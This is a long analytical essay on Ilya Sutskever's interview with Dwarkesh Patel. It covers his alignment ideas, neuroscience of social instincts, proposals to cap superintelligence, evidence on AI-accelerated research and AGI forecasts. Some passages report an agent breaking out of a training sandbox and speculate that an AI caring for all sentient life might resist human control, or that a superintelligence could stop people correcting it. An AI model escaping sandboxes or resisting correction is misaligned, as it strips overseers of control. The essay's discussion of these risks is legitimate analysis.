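Sutskever could answer that this, too, is unreliable generalization, since a programmer who writes careless code doesn't usually become hostile about everything else. That is fair, but "reliable" then has to mean that the right lesson carries over to new situations, rather than just any lesson, and someone still has to decide which lesson is right.

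In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, Mowshowitz (2025) was pleased that Sutskever made the connection but considers it an introductory point in the field. He also rejects the comparison behind it, because he doesn't think people generalize all that well. People who are kind to their neighbours have often been cruel to strangers, so human-level generalization might not be enough for a system with far more power than any person.

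### Care for sentient life

Sutskever's main suggestion about aims was to build an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically", meaning beings that can have experiences such as pleasure and pain. He thought this might be easier than making an AI care about human life alone, because the AI would itself be sentient.

He said that people feel empathy because their brains model others with the same circuit they use to model themselves, which saves effort. As evidence he mentioned people's empathy for animals, as well as mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. He argued that an efficient AI might likewise use its model of itself to understand other sentient beings, and come to care about them.

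Each step is open to doubt. There is no agreed test for whether an AI is sentient, and Sutskever gave no reason to think it would be. Neuroscientists first found mirror neurons in monkeys and still disagree about how much these neurons contribute to human empathy. Sutskever conceded that people may not have enough empathy for animals. People kill about 80 billion land animals a year for food, so a shared capacity to suffer has not protected the weaker species very well.

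Modelling someone's feelings also isn't the same as sharing their interests. A torturer needs a good idea of what his victim feels.

Patel objected to the goal itself. Even if it worked, he said, most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions or quadrillions of them. The world's 8 billion people would make up 0.8% of the total if there were a trillion sentient AIs, and 0.0008% if there were a quadrillion. An AI that gave each being equal weight would have little reason to put human needs first, and Patel doubted that this was the right criterion for anyone who wanted people to keep some control.

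Sutskever agreed that the idea might not be the best one, but he thought it had merit, and he wanted companies to have a short list of such ideas ready when they reached that situation. He could have added that caring about everyone doesn't require giving everyone equal weight, since people care about strangers and still put their own children first. But an AI that ranked others the same way might put other AIs first.

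Mowshowitz thinks the objection is nearly decisive. If AIs don't care about humans in particular, he sees no reason to expect humans to stay in control or to survive for long. OpenAI states a different aim in *Built for broad benefit*, where it says powerful systems must stay "aligned with human intent, and subject to human control". An AI that cared for all sentient life might resist that control whenever it judged that people were treating animals or other AIs badly.

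Sutskever also warned that a sufficiently powerful system that cared for sentient life in a very single-minded way might produce results "we might not like". He hoped that if the first few very powerful systems cared about people and other sentient beings, things could go well "at least for quite some time".

### How did evolution make people care about status?

To build such an AI, engineers would have to instill an abstract aim in a network that starts out with no knowledge. Sutskever said it was "really mysterious" how evolution did something similar with people.

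Sutskever found simple desires easy to explain. A sensor in the nose detects a chemical, and the genome can specify a connection between that sensor and the dopamine neurons that signal reward. He found it harder to explain why people care about social standing, which no sensor detects. Someone might infer from a pause, a glance and a memory of last month's meeting that a colleague has lost respect for her. Much of her brain takes part in that inference, yet the genome has somehow made her care about the result. Sutskever thought this concern had evolved fairly recently. He also thought evolution had instilled it very reliably, since even people with serious mental or emotional problems tend to care what others think of them.

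He had considered and rejected the idea that evolution might have hard-coded the location of the neurons whose activity a person should care about. The idea was based on the fact that neurons mostly communicate with their neighbours, so the brain forms regions for tasks such as speech, and these lie in roughly the same place in everyone.

Patel doubted this because other senses take over the visual areas of people born blind, who presumably still want to be liked. Sutskever's stronger objection was that when children have had half their brain surgically removed, the missing regions develop in the remaining half. If the locations can move that far, the genome can't be relying on them.

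The puzzle matters for alignment because AI companies face a similar problem. A program can easily check whether software passes its tests, but it can't directly measure kindness. A model may form a concept of kindness during training, but its engineers can't know in advance which units will represent it, so they can't simply connect those units to a reward.

### An answer from neuroscience

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, had worked on this problem since 2019 and had published a theory before Sutskever's interview. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain into two systems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, starts out random and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains reactions and drives that the genome specifies.

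Fear of spiders shows how the two could work together:

1. A crude detector in the brainstem reacts to something small and dark that scuttles across the field of view, and the person flinches.
2. The flinch directs her attention to the spider, which keeps her brain from linking the fright to whatever she was daydreaming about.
3. A group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch from what the cortex was representing just before it.
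4. The cortex has formed a concept of spiders, which is active both when she sees one and when she hears the word. The predictor learns to respond to that concept, and its output can set off the reaction by itself.

Suppose the predictor's output starts at 0, a flinch counts as 1, and each encounter closes half the remaining gap. After three encounters the output is 0.875. If a friend now tells her there is a spider on her back, she may flinch without having seen anything.

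This would solve Sutskever's problem with location. The genome doesn't need to specify where the cortex will store the concept of a spider, because the predictor learns to use whichever neurons help predict the flinch. Surgeons who remove half of a child's cortex leave the brainstem in place, so the crude detectors there could still train new predictors.

To explain social feelings, Byrnes proposes that the brainstem has similar detectors for faces, voices and the way people walk. They switch on a signal that means roughly "thinking of another person". The signal briefly turns attention away from one's own body, so that the steering system can treat any feeling the cortex produces then as the other person's. A friend's pleasure is therefore rewarding, and so is an enemy's pain. Byrnes calls this the compassion/spite circuit.

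The circuit would also produce a desire for status. It responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is often thinking about you. Wanting a friend to feel pleasure then becomes wanting her to feel pleasure when she thinks about you, which is a drive to be liked and admired.

Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organization Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, discussed the theory on a later episode of Patel's podcast. As an example, he said he would feel ashamed if Yann LeCun heard him describe LeCun's ideas badly, even though neither LeCun nor podcasts existed when humans evolved the capacity for shame. He told Patel that Byrnes essentially has an answer to Sutskever's question, but he called the theory "very speculative" and said it was hard to name exactly which experiment should come next.

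Marblestone was likely to find the theory appealing. As he recalls in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialized cost functions, which tell different parts of it what to learn. Byrnes is very confident about the crude detectors and the predictors, but he describes his account of particular social instincts as much more speculative, and oversimplified at best.

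In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests reverse-engineering these instincts as one path to safe AGI. A company applying the theory might give a model a few crude signals of human distress or approval and let learned predictors extend them to unforeseen situations.

Byrnes's theory also undermines Sutskever's argument about sentient life. Sutskever expected care to emerge because a brain uses the same model to represent itself and others. In that theory, the shared model only supplies information about what another person feels. Separate inherited machinery determines whether the observer welcomes that feeling, and it can just as well produce spite as care. An AI without such machinery might understand suffering perfectly and still be indifferent to it.

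Patel saw human desires as a possible success story for alignment, because the old parts of the brain drive people to pursue success without any concept of what success is. The cortex works out what it means in the modern world. Mowshowitz called the record a "highly mixed bag" because evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people use contraception. He wrote that "we're doomed" if superintelligent AIs follow our intentions only as well as people follow what evolution selected for.

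### A cap on power

Sutskever thought that limiting the power of the strongest superintelligence would address many of these concerns, but he wasn't sure how to do it. He expected several such systems to appear at about the same time, and said that one running on a continent-sized computer cluster could be really powerful. He said it would be nice to have some way of restraining them "or some kind of agreement or something."

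The size of a cluster would be the easiest thing to limit, since large data centres are hard to hide. But if better ideas matter more than bigger computers, as he thinks, the safe limit would have to fall every time researchers found a more efficient way for models to learn. A test of ability on release day could miss his "superintelligent 15-year-old", which would know very little at first and could learn its way past the limit after passing.

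Mowshowitz didn't know how to cap a superintelligence either, and wasn't sure the idea was coherent. He also took "agreement" to mean one between the AIs, which would probably not include people. Sutskever may have meant one between the companies that build them.

He had signed a clearer version with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in May 2023, when he was still at OpenAI. They suggested that leading companies could agree on how fast AI capability may grow each year, and that an international authority could inspect projects above some threshold. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that the three wanted the public to decide democratically on the limits and goals of such systems. They also warned against applying the same standards to much weaker technology.

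On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman returned to the subject in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They argued, much as Sutskever had, that even a perfectly aligned AI, if it is vastly beyond our understanding, "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

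OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Perplexity comes directly from the loss in the scaling laws:

perplexity = e^L

L is the average loss, and e is about 2.718. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The Chinchilla formula gives these values:

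| Case | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 7.0 |
| 100 times the compute, with more text | 1.81 | 6.1 |
| A perfect predictor | 1.69 | 5.4 |

Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum allowed score. That minimum would have to be precise, because a hundredfold increase in compute changes the score by less than one.

Perplexity is also a strange way to compare AI with people. In 2022 researchers at Redwood Research found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, so by this measure AI overtook people years ago. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at long tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Sutskever's young learner might predict text badly when released and still be more dangerous than a model that predicts it very well.

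OpenAI's proposal partly allows for this, since the first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin points out that the post doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes a little too far, because a duty to prove that safeguards work would be a real limit if an independent body judged the proof, though Downes is probably right if each company judges its own.

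Sutskever also suggested that a superintelligence could be limited to a narrow field and still be useful, with one company's system excelling at litigation and another's at some other complicated work. Patel replied that a system able to learn like a person could learn every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but trusted his intuition that companies would specialize, because catching up with a rival's accumulated learning would be so expensive. If he is right, only expense will keep each system narrow, and that won't stop a company willing to pay for a broader one.

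### An agent that gets tired of its goals

Sutskever also wondered whether the answer was to "not build an RL agent in the usual sense". Such an agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. He called people "semi-RL agents", because they pursue a reward until their emotions make them tire of it, and then pursue another.

A small calculation shows why this might help. Suppose an AI has 100 hours to divide between two good causes and earns 1.01 points per hour on the first and 1 point per hour on the second. To get the most points it will spend all 100 hours on the first cause, although it is only 1% better. Now suppose each cause becomes less rewarding the longer the AI works on it, so that its score is

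1.01√x + √(100 − x)

where x is the number of hours it spends on the first cause. The best choice is then 50.5 hours on the first and 49.5 on the second. An AI with such a reward would be less likely to sacrifice everything else to one goal, which was Sutskever's worry about single-minded care for sentient life.

The second AI is still maximizing a score, though, and money, computing power and freedom from interruption would help it with both causes. It might therefore seek them as much as the first AI would, just as people with varied interests can still be ambitious.

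Sutskever also compared AI with other imperfect agents. He described the market as short-sighted, evolution as very intelligent in some ways and very dumb in others, and the American government as "a never-ending fight between three parts". These examples suggest an AI with parts that limit each other's power. Such a design works only if no part becomes much stronger than the rest and the parts don't join forces, which is hard to ensure in a system that keeps learning.

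Sutskever didn't say what he would build instead of an RL agent, and his plans make it hard to guess, because an AI that learns to be a doctor by trial and error has to care whether its attempts succeed. Customers will also prefer one that doesn't lose interest halfway through a job. Byrnes's work on social instincts suggests one way to make such an agent less ruthless, but he isn't optimistic. In *AI Genius Returns to Warn of Ruthless*, Shapira introduces him as someone who still expects a "ruthless, sociopathic" superintelligence.

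### Joining people to their AIs

Sutskever thought that even if the first superintelligences were benevolent, the long-run outcome would still be uncertain. A government might provide everyone with a high income, but political systems eventually change, and a later government might not.

In one possible future, everyone has an AI that does what they ask. It earns money for its owner, argues for her interests in politics and sends her a short report, and she replies, "Great, keep it up." Sutskever called this precarious because she is no longer a participant.

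His solution, which he said he didn't like, was for people to become part AI through "some kind of Neuralink++", an advanced version of the brain implants made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink. They would then understand whatever their AI understood, so they would be fully involved in its decisions.

Mowshowitz gave him credit for admitting that nobody has a great solution, but did not think implants would solve any of the problems. People would keep handing decisions to AI because anyone who didn't would fall behind. If an AI makes a decision in one second and its owner needs another nine to take part, the AI could make ten decisions alone in the time they make one together. Each owner would be tempted to stop taking part, even if every step were voluntary and nothing went wrong.

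An implant also carries signals in both directions. If an AI can give a person all of its understanding, it may be able to change what she wants, and then her agreement would no longer show that she was in control.

### "You've got to be showing the thing"

Sutskever said that over the past year he had come to think it was more important to release AI step by step and in advance. He compared imagining a future AI to imagining old age. A young person can talk about being frail but will find it hard to feel what frailty is like. He thought most AI researchers had the same difficulty with future AI, and that the only remedy was to show people powerful systems.

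Patel had already given him another reason, saying he couldn't think of an engineering discipline that had made its products safer mainly by thinking about safety. Aeroplanes crash less often and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find because people used both, noticed failures and fixed them.

That record is a strong argument for releasing systems whose failures people can survive and study. After an aeroplane crashes, for example, the manufacturer can change the next one. The argument is much weaker for a superintelligence that could stop people from correcting it. Gradual release helps only if the dangerous behaviour first appears in a system too weak to do great harm.

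Mowshowitz criticized this part of the interview most harshly. In his view, Sutskever "essentially despairs of having a substantive plan" beyond showing AI to everyone early and often and hoping for the best. He called this a strategy of muddling through. He thought that by the time people could see what powerful AI was like, they would probably have lost most of their ability to steer it. He found Sutskever's thinking about alignment relatively shallow in key ways, but thought Sutskever was well ahead of most others because he knew what he didn't know.

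The criticism of what Sutskever said publicly is fair. SSI may have better ideas that it keeps secret, but a company can't reassure the public with a safety plan that nobody outside it has examined.

### Three predictions, one year later

Sutskever predicted that, as AI became more powerful, rival companies would cooperate on safety, governments and the public would want to act, and AI companies would become "much more paranoid". Mowshowitz replied at the time that what he had seen so far didn't suggest people would become more responsible and cooperative. A year later, the record is mixed but more favourable to Sutskever than Mowshowitz's reply suggested.

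Rival companies had begun cooperating before the interview. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, which was probably the "first small step" Sutskever mentioned. On 5 December 2026 the two companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Each had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They told the US government before announcing anything, and both are withholding their methods. This is serious cooperation over a specific danger, but it doesn't limit what either company builds.

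The public and politicians also wanted to act, though partly for reasons that Sutskever hadn't mentioned. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both American parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. By early December members of Congress had made three major proposals to let the government block dangerous models, as Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet*, but none had become law. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 and August 2028. Sutskever's prediction that the public and politicians would want to act has held up, but governments have done much less than he might have hoped.

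The evidence on caution is the most contradictory. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it suspended training and tests of its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent broke out of a training sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. In November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Landymore (2026) adds in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

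But in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause even if its rivals carried on. The critics who called it "not a safe AI company" in November cited that decision, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The later delay doesn't reverse that decision, because Anthropic chose the length itself and can choose differently next time, whereas a binding commitment is meant to hold even when keeping it hurts the company. Both companies have become more worried, as Sutskever expected, but neither has stopped competing.

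He had also predicted that companies would converge on a strategy. On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development, and within hours OpenAI called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The two proposals could conflict in practice, because a speed limit would let AI reach any level of power if it got there slowly, while OpenAI's limits would stop it at each threshold until the safeguards were ready. Neither proposal includes a way to make an AI care about people, or about sentient life.

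## How soon did he expect it, and how fast would the world change?

About 82 minutes into the interview, Patel asked when to expect a system that can learn as well as a human and become superhuman as a result. Sutskever answered, "I think like 5 to 20," and confirmed that he meant years. Counted from November 2025, that is late 2030 to late 2045.

The question combined two events, a machine that learns like a person and the superhuman one it turns into, and Sutskever didn't say which one his estimate was for. The difference matters at the early end of the range if the learner needs two or three years of work before it overtakes people. He also gave no probabilities. If the range is an 80% interval, with an equal chance of missing on each side, he saw about a 10% chance of arrival before late 2030, but he may have meant the range more loosely.

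### Stupendous revenue, and perhaps no profit

Sutskever expected current methods to keep improving and then level off. He expected the leading companies to look much alike until someone released a system built on a different approach. Rivals would then try to work out how it was done, and he thought the companies' technical approaches would probably converge again.

Patel suggested calling it a stall if AI companies earned no more than the low hundreds of billions of dollars. Sutskever didn't adopt that number. He expected "stupendous" revenue even in a stall, but perhaps no profit, because companies would have to work so hard to stand out from one another.

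His prediction about revenue came true within a year. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures that Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, took from Anthropic's stock-market filing. Quarterly revenue in 2026 rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, then $17.0 billion. Sacra estimates that by the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at $80 billion a year.

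It is less clear whether Anthropic is profitable. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had told prospective investors it had positive adjusted operating income in the second quarter. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million, or 3% of revenue. Its adjusted margin was 15%, but that figure excludes the shares it pays its staff, which are a cost to its owners. In its November report on the filing, Fortune also wrote that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals about 11 years of revenue at October's rate.

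Anthropic mainly blamed the loss on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. That suggests a shortage of chips more than trouble standing out from rivals, so the result fits Sutskever's prediction better than his reason for it.

Sutskever expected enormous revenue whether or not the technology stalled, so none of this shows whether it is stalling. Patel's threshold doesn't settle the question either. If Anthropic kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, its revenue would reach an annual rate of more than $200 billion by the second quarter of 2027, whether or not its models learned any more like people.

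### One model in every job

Patel saw two ways for an AI that learns like a person to become superintelligent. It might become as good as people at machine learning research and improve its own algorithm. Or, with its algorithm unchanged, a company could put copies of it into jobs across the economy, let each copy learn its job, and combine what they had learned. People can't merge their minds, so no one has had the experience of every profession.

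American labour statistics list more than 800 occupations. If each took two years to learn, a person could learn about 20 in a 40-year career. A company that put one copy of an AI model in each occupation could have them all learned in two years, and a model combining what the copies learned would have more than 1,600 years of experience.

The weakest step is combining what the copies learn. Each copy stores what it learns as changes to its weights, and changes that work separately can cancel out when combined. If the copy in an accounts office raises a weight by 0.4 and the copy in a hospital lowers the same weight by 0.4, averaging them returns the weight to its original value. The company could instead gather records of all the copies' work and train one model on them, but that would be slower, and many hospitals and law firms would refuse to share their records. These are practical obstacles,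 though, and Patel was arguing that such a system should be physically possible, since people and digital computers both exist.

### How Sutskever replied

When Patel asked whether this would cause an intelligence explosion, Sutskever answered in terms of economic growth. He thought rapid growth was likely because once AI could learn jobs quickly, there would be strong pressure to use it everywhere unless regulation prevented that. But he thought the pace was hard to predict because the world is so large and some parts of it change much more slowly than others. He expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster.

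Sutskever gave no figure for economic growth. An economy that grows by 7% a year doubles in about ten years, and one that grows by 30% doubles in under three. Either rate would be very rapid for a rich country, but people would have far less time to adjust to 30% growth.

The size of the world is a good reason to expect slower growth. Suppose a new factory takes one year to design and three to approve and build. A designer who works a hundred times as fast brings the opening forward by less than a year. These delays limit how fast output can grow, but the combined model could still become superintelligent before most of the factories were approved.

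Patel then asked why the first company with such a learner wouldn't keep the benefits for itself. Sutskever answered that in the past, when one company made an advance, others soon produced something similar and competition pushed prices down. He also expected the specialization he had described when he proposed narrow superintelligences.

Patel objected that this requires several companies to get the learner at about the same time, because a company that got it first could put a copy in every job before any other company had it. Sutskever answered only with his intuition and the old joke that theory and practice are the same in theory but not in practice.

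He thinks the effort of catching up would deter rivals, but this fits poorly with his description of a learner that masters a job from little experience. The better it learns, the less a head start is worth. His argument is stronger where the experience itself is scarce, because a rival can buy more chips but can't quickly find a thousand patients with a rare disease.

Patel mentioned the common idea that "a million Ilyas in a server" would soon invent a superintelligence, and asked what copies of Sutskever would add to research. In his last reply, Sutskever said he didn't know, but that more copies would definitely bring diminishing returns, because a research group needs people who think differently from one another.

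A small calculation supports him. If each of 50 researchers has an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.5%. But suppose the 50 are copies of one researcher and share a blind spot, which leaves them with no chance on half of all problems and a 20% chance each on the other half. Each copy still succeeds 10% of the time on average, but together they solve only about half the problems.

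Sutskever thinks that today's models have this weakness because companies pretrain them on much the same data, and that differences begin to appear only in reinforcement learning. As a remedy, he suggested letting agents working on a problem see what the others are trying, which gives them a reason to try something else. His point about copies applies to invention and doesn't rebut Patel's main argument, because a company can combine what an AI bookkeeper and an AI paralegal know even if the two don't have different ideas.

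### The idea everyone was "locked into"

Earlier in the interview, Sutskever had complained that everyone was locked into "one big idea", self-improving AI, because there were fewer ideas than companies. He was discussing what companies should aspire to build, and he proposed an AI that cares about sentient life instead. He didn't argue that self-improvement would fail, and he didn't dispute Patel's suggestion that a learner might improve its own algorithm.

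By late 2026, researchers had measured how much AI was speeding up AI research. The most detailed measurements come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

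In May, METR (2026) had criticized an Anthropic risk report for drawing conclusions from a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions, which was a reason not to rely on employees' impressions again. This time the main measure was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic calculates for its own models, including unreleased ones.

According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, scores on that index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimated the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models therefore improved nearly twice as fast after October 2025, at least on the well-specified tasks that make up most of the index.

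The result depends on the method of analysis, and other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible reasons, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. The choice of tests may also matter. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on difficult mathematics.

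### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Since 80% of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7, on this estimate AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. METR didn't think faster growth in training compute could explain the change.

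Outsiders can't check that judgement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Some of the dispute is about whether the speedup has reached a factor of 2. Anthropic's safety policy treats progress at twice the fastest earlier rate as a warning threshold, if AI is a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that one indicator in the private version implied 1.97. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that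 they posed little risk of catastrophe. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The companies' own figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. In September, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to Infobae's October report on Anthropic's filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If the pace of progress only doubled while code output rose that much, most of the extra code did little to improve the models.

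At OpenAI, agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI put the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The same article quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are "still central to AI development".

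Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) suggests a cause closer to Sutskever's view. It tested several possible growth curves on four measures of AI ability. Progress on three had sped up, and the best explanation was that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as older models. Progress on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, had not sped up. A new method had therefore produced one acceleration before AI did much of the research. But METR compared recent progress with a period that already included the first year of reasoning models, so their arrival can't easily explain the later doubling.

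### What a faster pace would do to "5 to 20"

Sutskever didn't say whether his range of 5 to 20 years allowed for AI doing part of the research. If he assumed research would continue at its old pace, and it has gone twice as fast since he spoke, the range would shrink to 2.5 to 10 years, or mid-2028 to late 2035.

That calculation assumes AI speeds up the search for a new principle of learning as much as it speeds up progress on an index of checkable tasks. It may not, because Epoch AI found models weak at the kind of judgement needed to decide which idea is worth pursuing. But sample efficiency is easy to score. An agent can train a small network on a fixed amount of text, measure the result, change the method and try again thousands of times. If the missing principle shows up in small experiments, automated researchers could be well suited to finding it.

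The pace could also keep rising. Two years at twice the old speed bring four years' worth of progress. If the speed doubles again in the second year, they bring six. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same.)

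### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's findings quickly led the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, to shorten its forecasts. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that real progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029, and no other member of the group expected it sooner. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

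They used several methods. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and employees' own estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. The results agree fairly well, but nearly all depend on data from Anthropic, so an error in that data would affect most of them. Before the METR report, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

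Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts something less demanding, which he calls "minimal AGI": an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. In an earlier forecast, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he expected full AGI, covering even exceptional human achievements, three to six years after minimal AGI. On 25 November, according to a report on Digg, he raised his estimate of the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65%. Nextgov/FCW reported that month, in *'I was seriously wrong'*, that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

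| Forecaster | What would have to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person and so becomes superhuman | 2030 to 2045 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
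| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Legg | An agent that can do most people's typical cognitive tasks | 65% chance before 2028 |

The dates conflict less than they seem to because they refer to different systems. A company could train an AI on millions of scored experiments until it does research better than any human team, even if it still needs far more practice than a person to learn a new job. That AI would meet the AI Futures Project's first target, but it wouldn't be the system Sutskever describes. His "superintelligent 15-year-old" would fail Legg's test on the day of its release because it wouldn't yet know how to do most jobs.

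The forecast of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is much harder to reconcile with his own forecast. If such AI arrives before 2028, either current methods will have gone much further than he expected, or somebody will have found the missing idea years before his range begins.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, whose *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* also appeared in November 2026, give no such date. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume it leads to superintelligence. They think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on its capabilities.

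Sutskever makes a similar point about the size of the world but gives it less weight. At the start of the interview, Patel suggested that the average person would notice little difference even as AI became extremely powerful. Sutskever disagreed, saying that economic forces would spread AI through the economy and that people would feel its impact "very strongly". In the view of Kapoor and colleagues, even a system that could learn any job would need a hospital to decide which decisions it may make, an insurer to cover its mistakes and a regulator to approve it.

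## How did commentators read it, and did the laboratories change course?

Most commentators thought the interview supported something they already believed. Critics of language models took it as an admission, and business writers took it as a warning about spending. Several commentators credited Sutskever with stronger claims than he made. The leading laboratories kept buying chips and looking for new ideas, and nothing published so far shows that the interview changed a decision at any of them.

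### How the headline grew

Summaries of the interview attribute "The age of scaling is over" and "there is only one internet" to Sutskever, but neither sentence is in the transcript.

The first grew out of the line "we're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research" in Patel's title. A day later the newsletter writer Saanya Ojha described this as a declaration by Sutskever, in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*. On 31 December Bytepawn's *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress* quoted only the phrase "age of scaling", which was accurate, and added in its own words that this age was over. By April 2026 the website 2ooks had a summary of the interview that quoted the whole sentence from Patel's title as if Sutskever had said it.

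The second sentence is close to something he said a year earlier, in his NeurIPS talk of December 2024. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* quotes it as "we have but one internet", and the news report that Low reposted has "There's only one internet". The 2ooks summary also lists synthetic data among the things he thinks progress requires. He mentioned synthetic data in the talk but not in the interview with Patel, so the summary's writer probably confused the two.

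The business press stated his claims more strongly than he did. Calcalist wrote that reliance on scaling "has hit a wall" and had stalled progress, but he said neither. It also reported that he calls models' unevenness "jaggedness", a word that appears only in Patel's chapter title.

These changes matter because the stronger claim is much easier to refute. Anyone who thought Sutskever had said scaling was finished could take the models of 2026 as proof that he was wrong and his clarifying post of 28 November as a retreat.

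### A concession to the sceptics?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste*, took the interview as vindication. He wrote that essentially everything Sutskever said was already in two of his own articles. In the first, from 2018, Marcus argued that neural networks need more built-in structure and that researchers should combine them with explicit rules and symbols, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. In the second, from 2022, he predicted that scaling would reach diminishing returns and that models would keep making things up and reasoning badly. The Obsolete Newsletter credits Marcus with coining the phrase "deep learning is hitting a wall". By 2024 the phrase was so common that the newsletter's author had used it without knowing where it came from.

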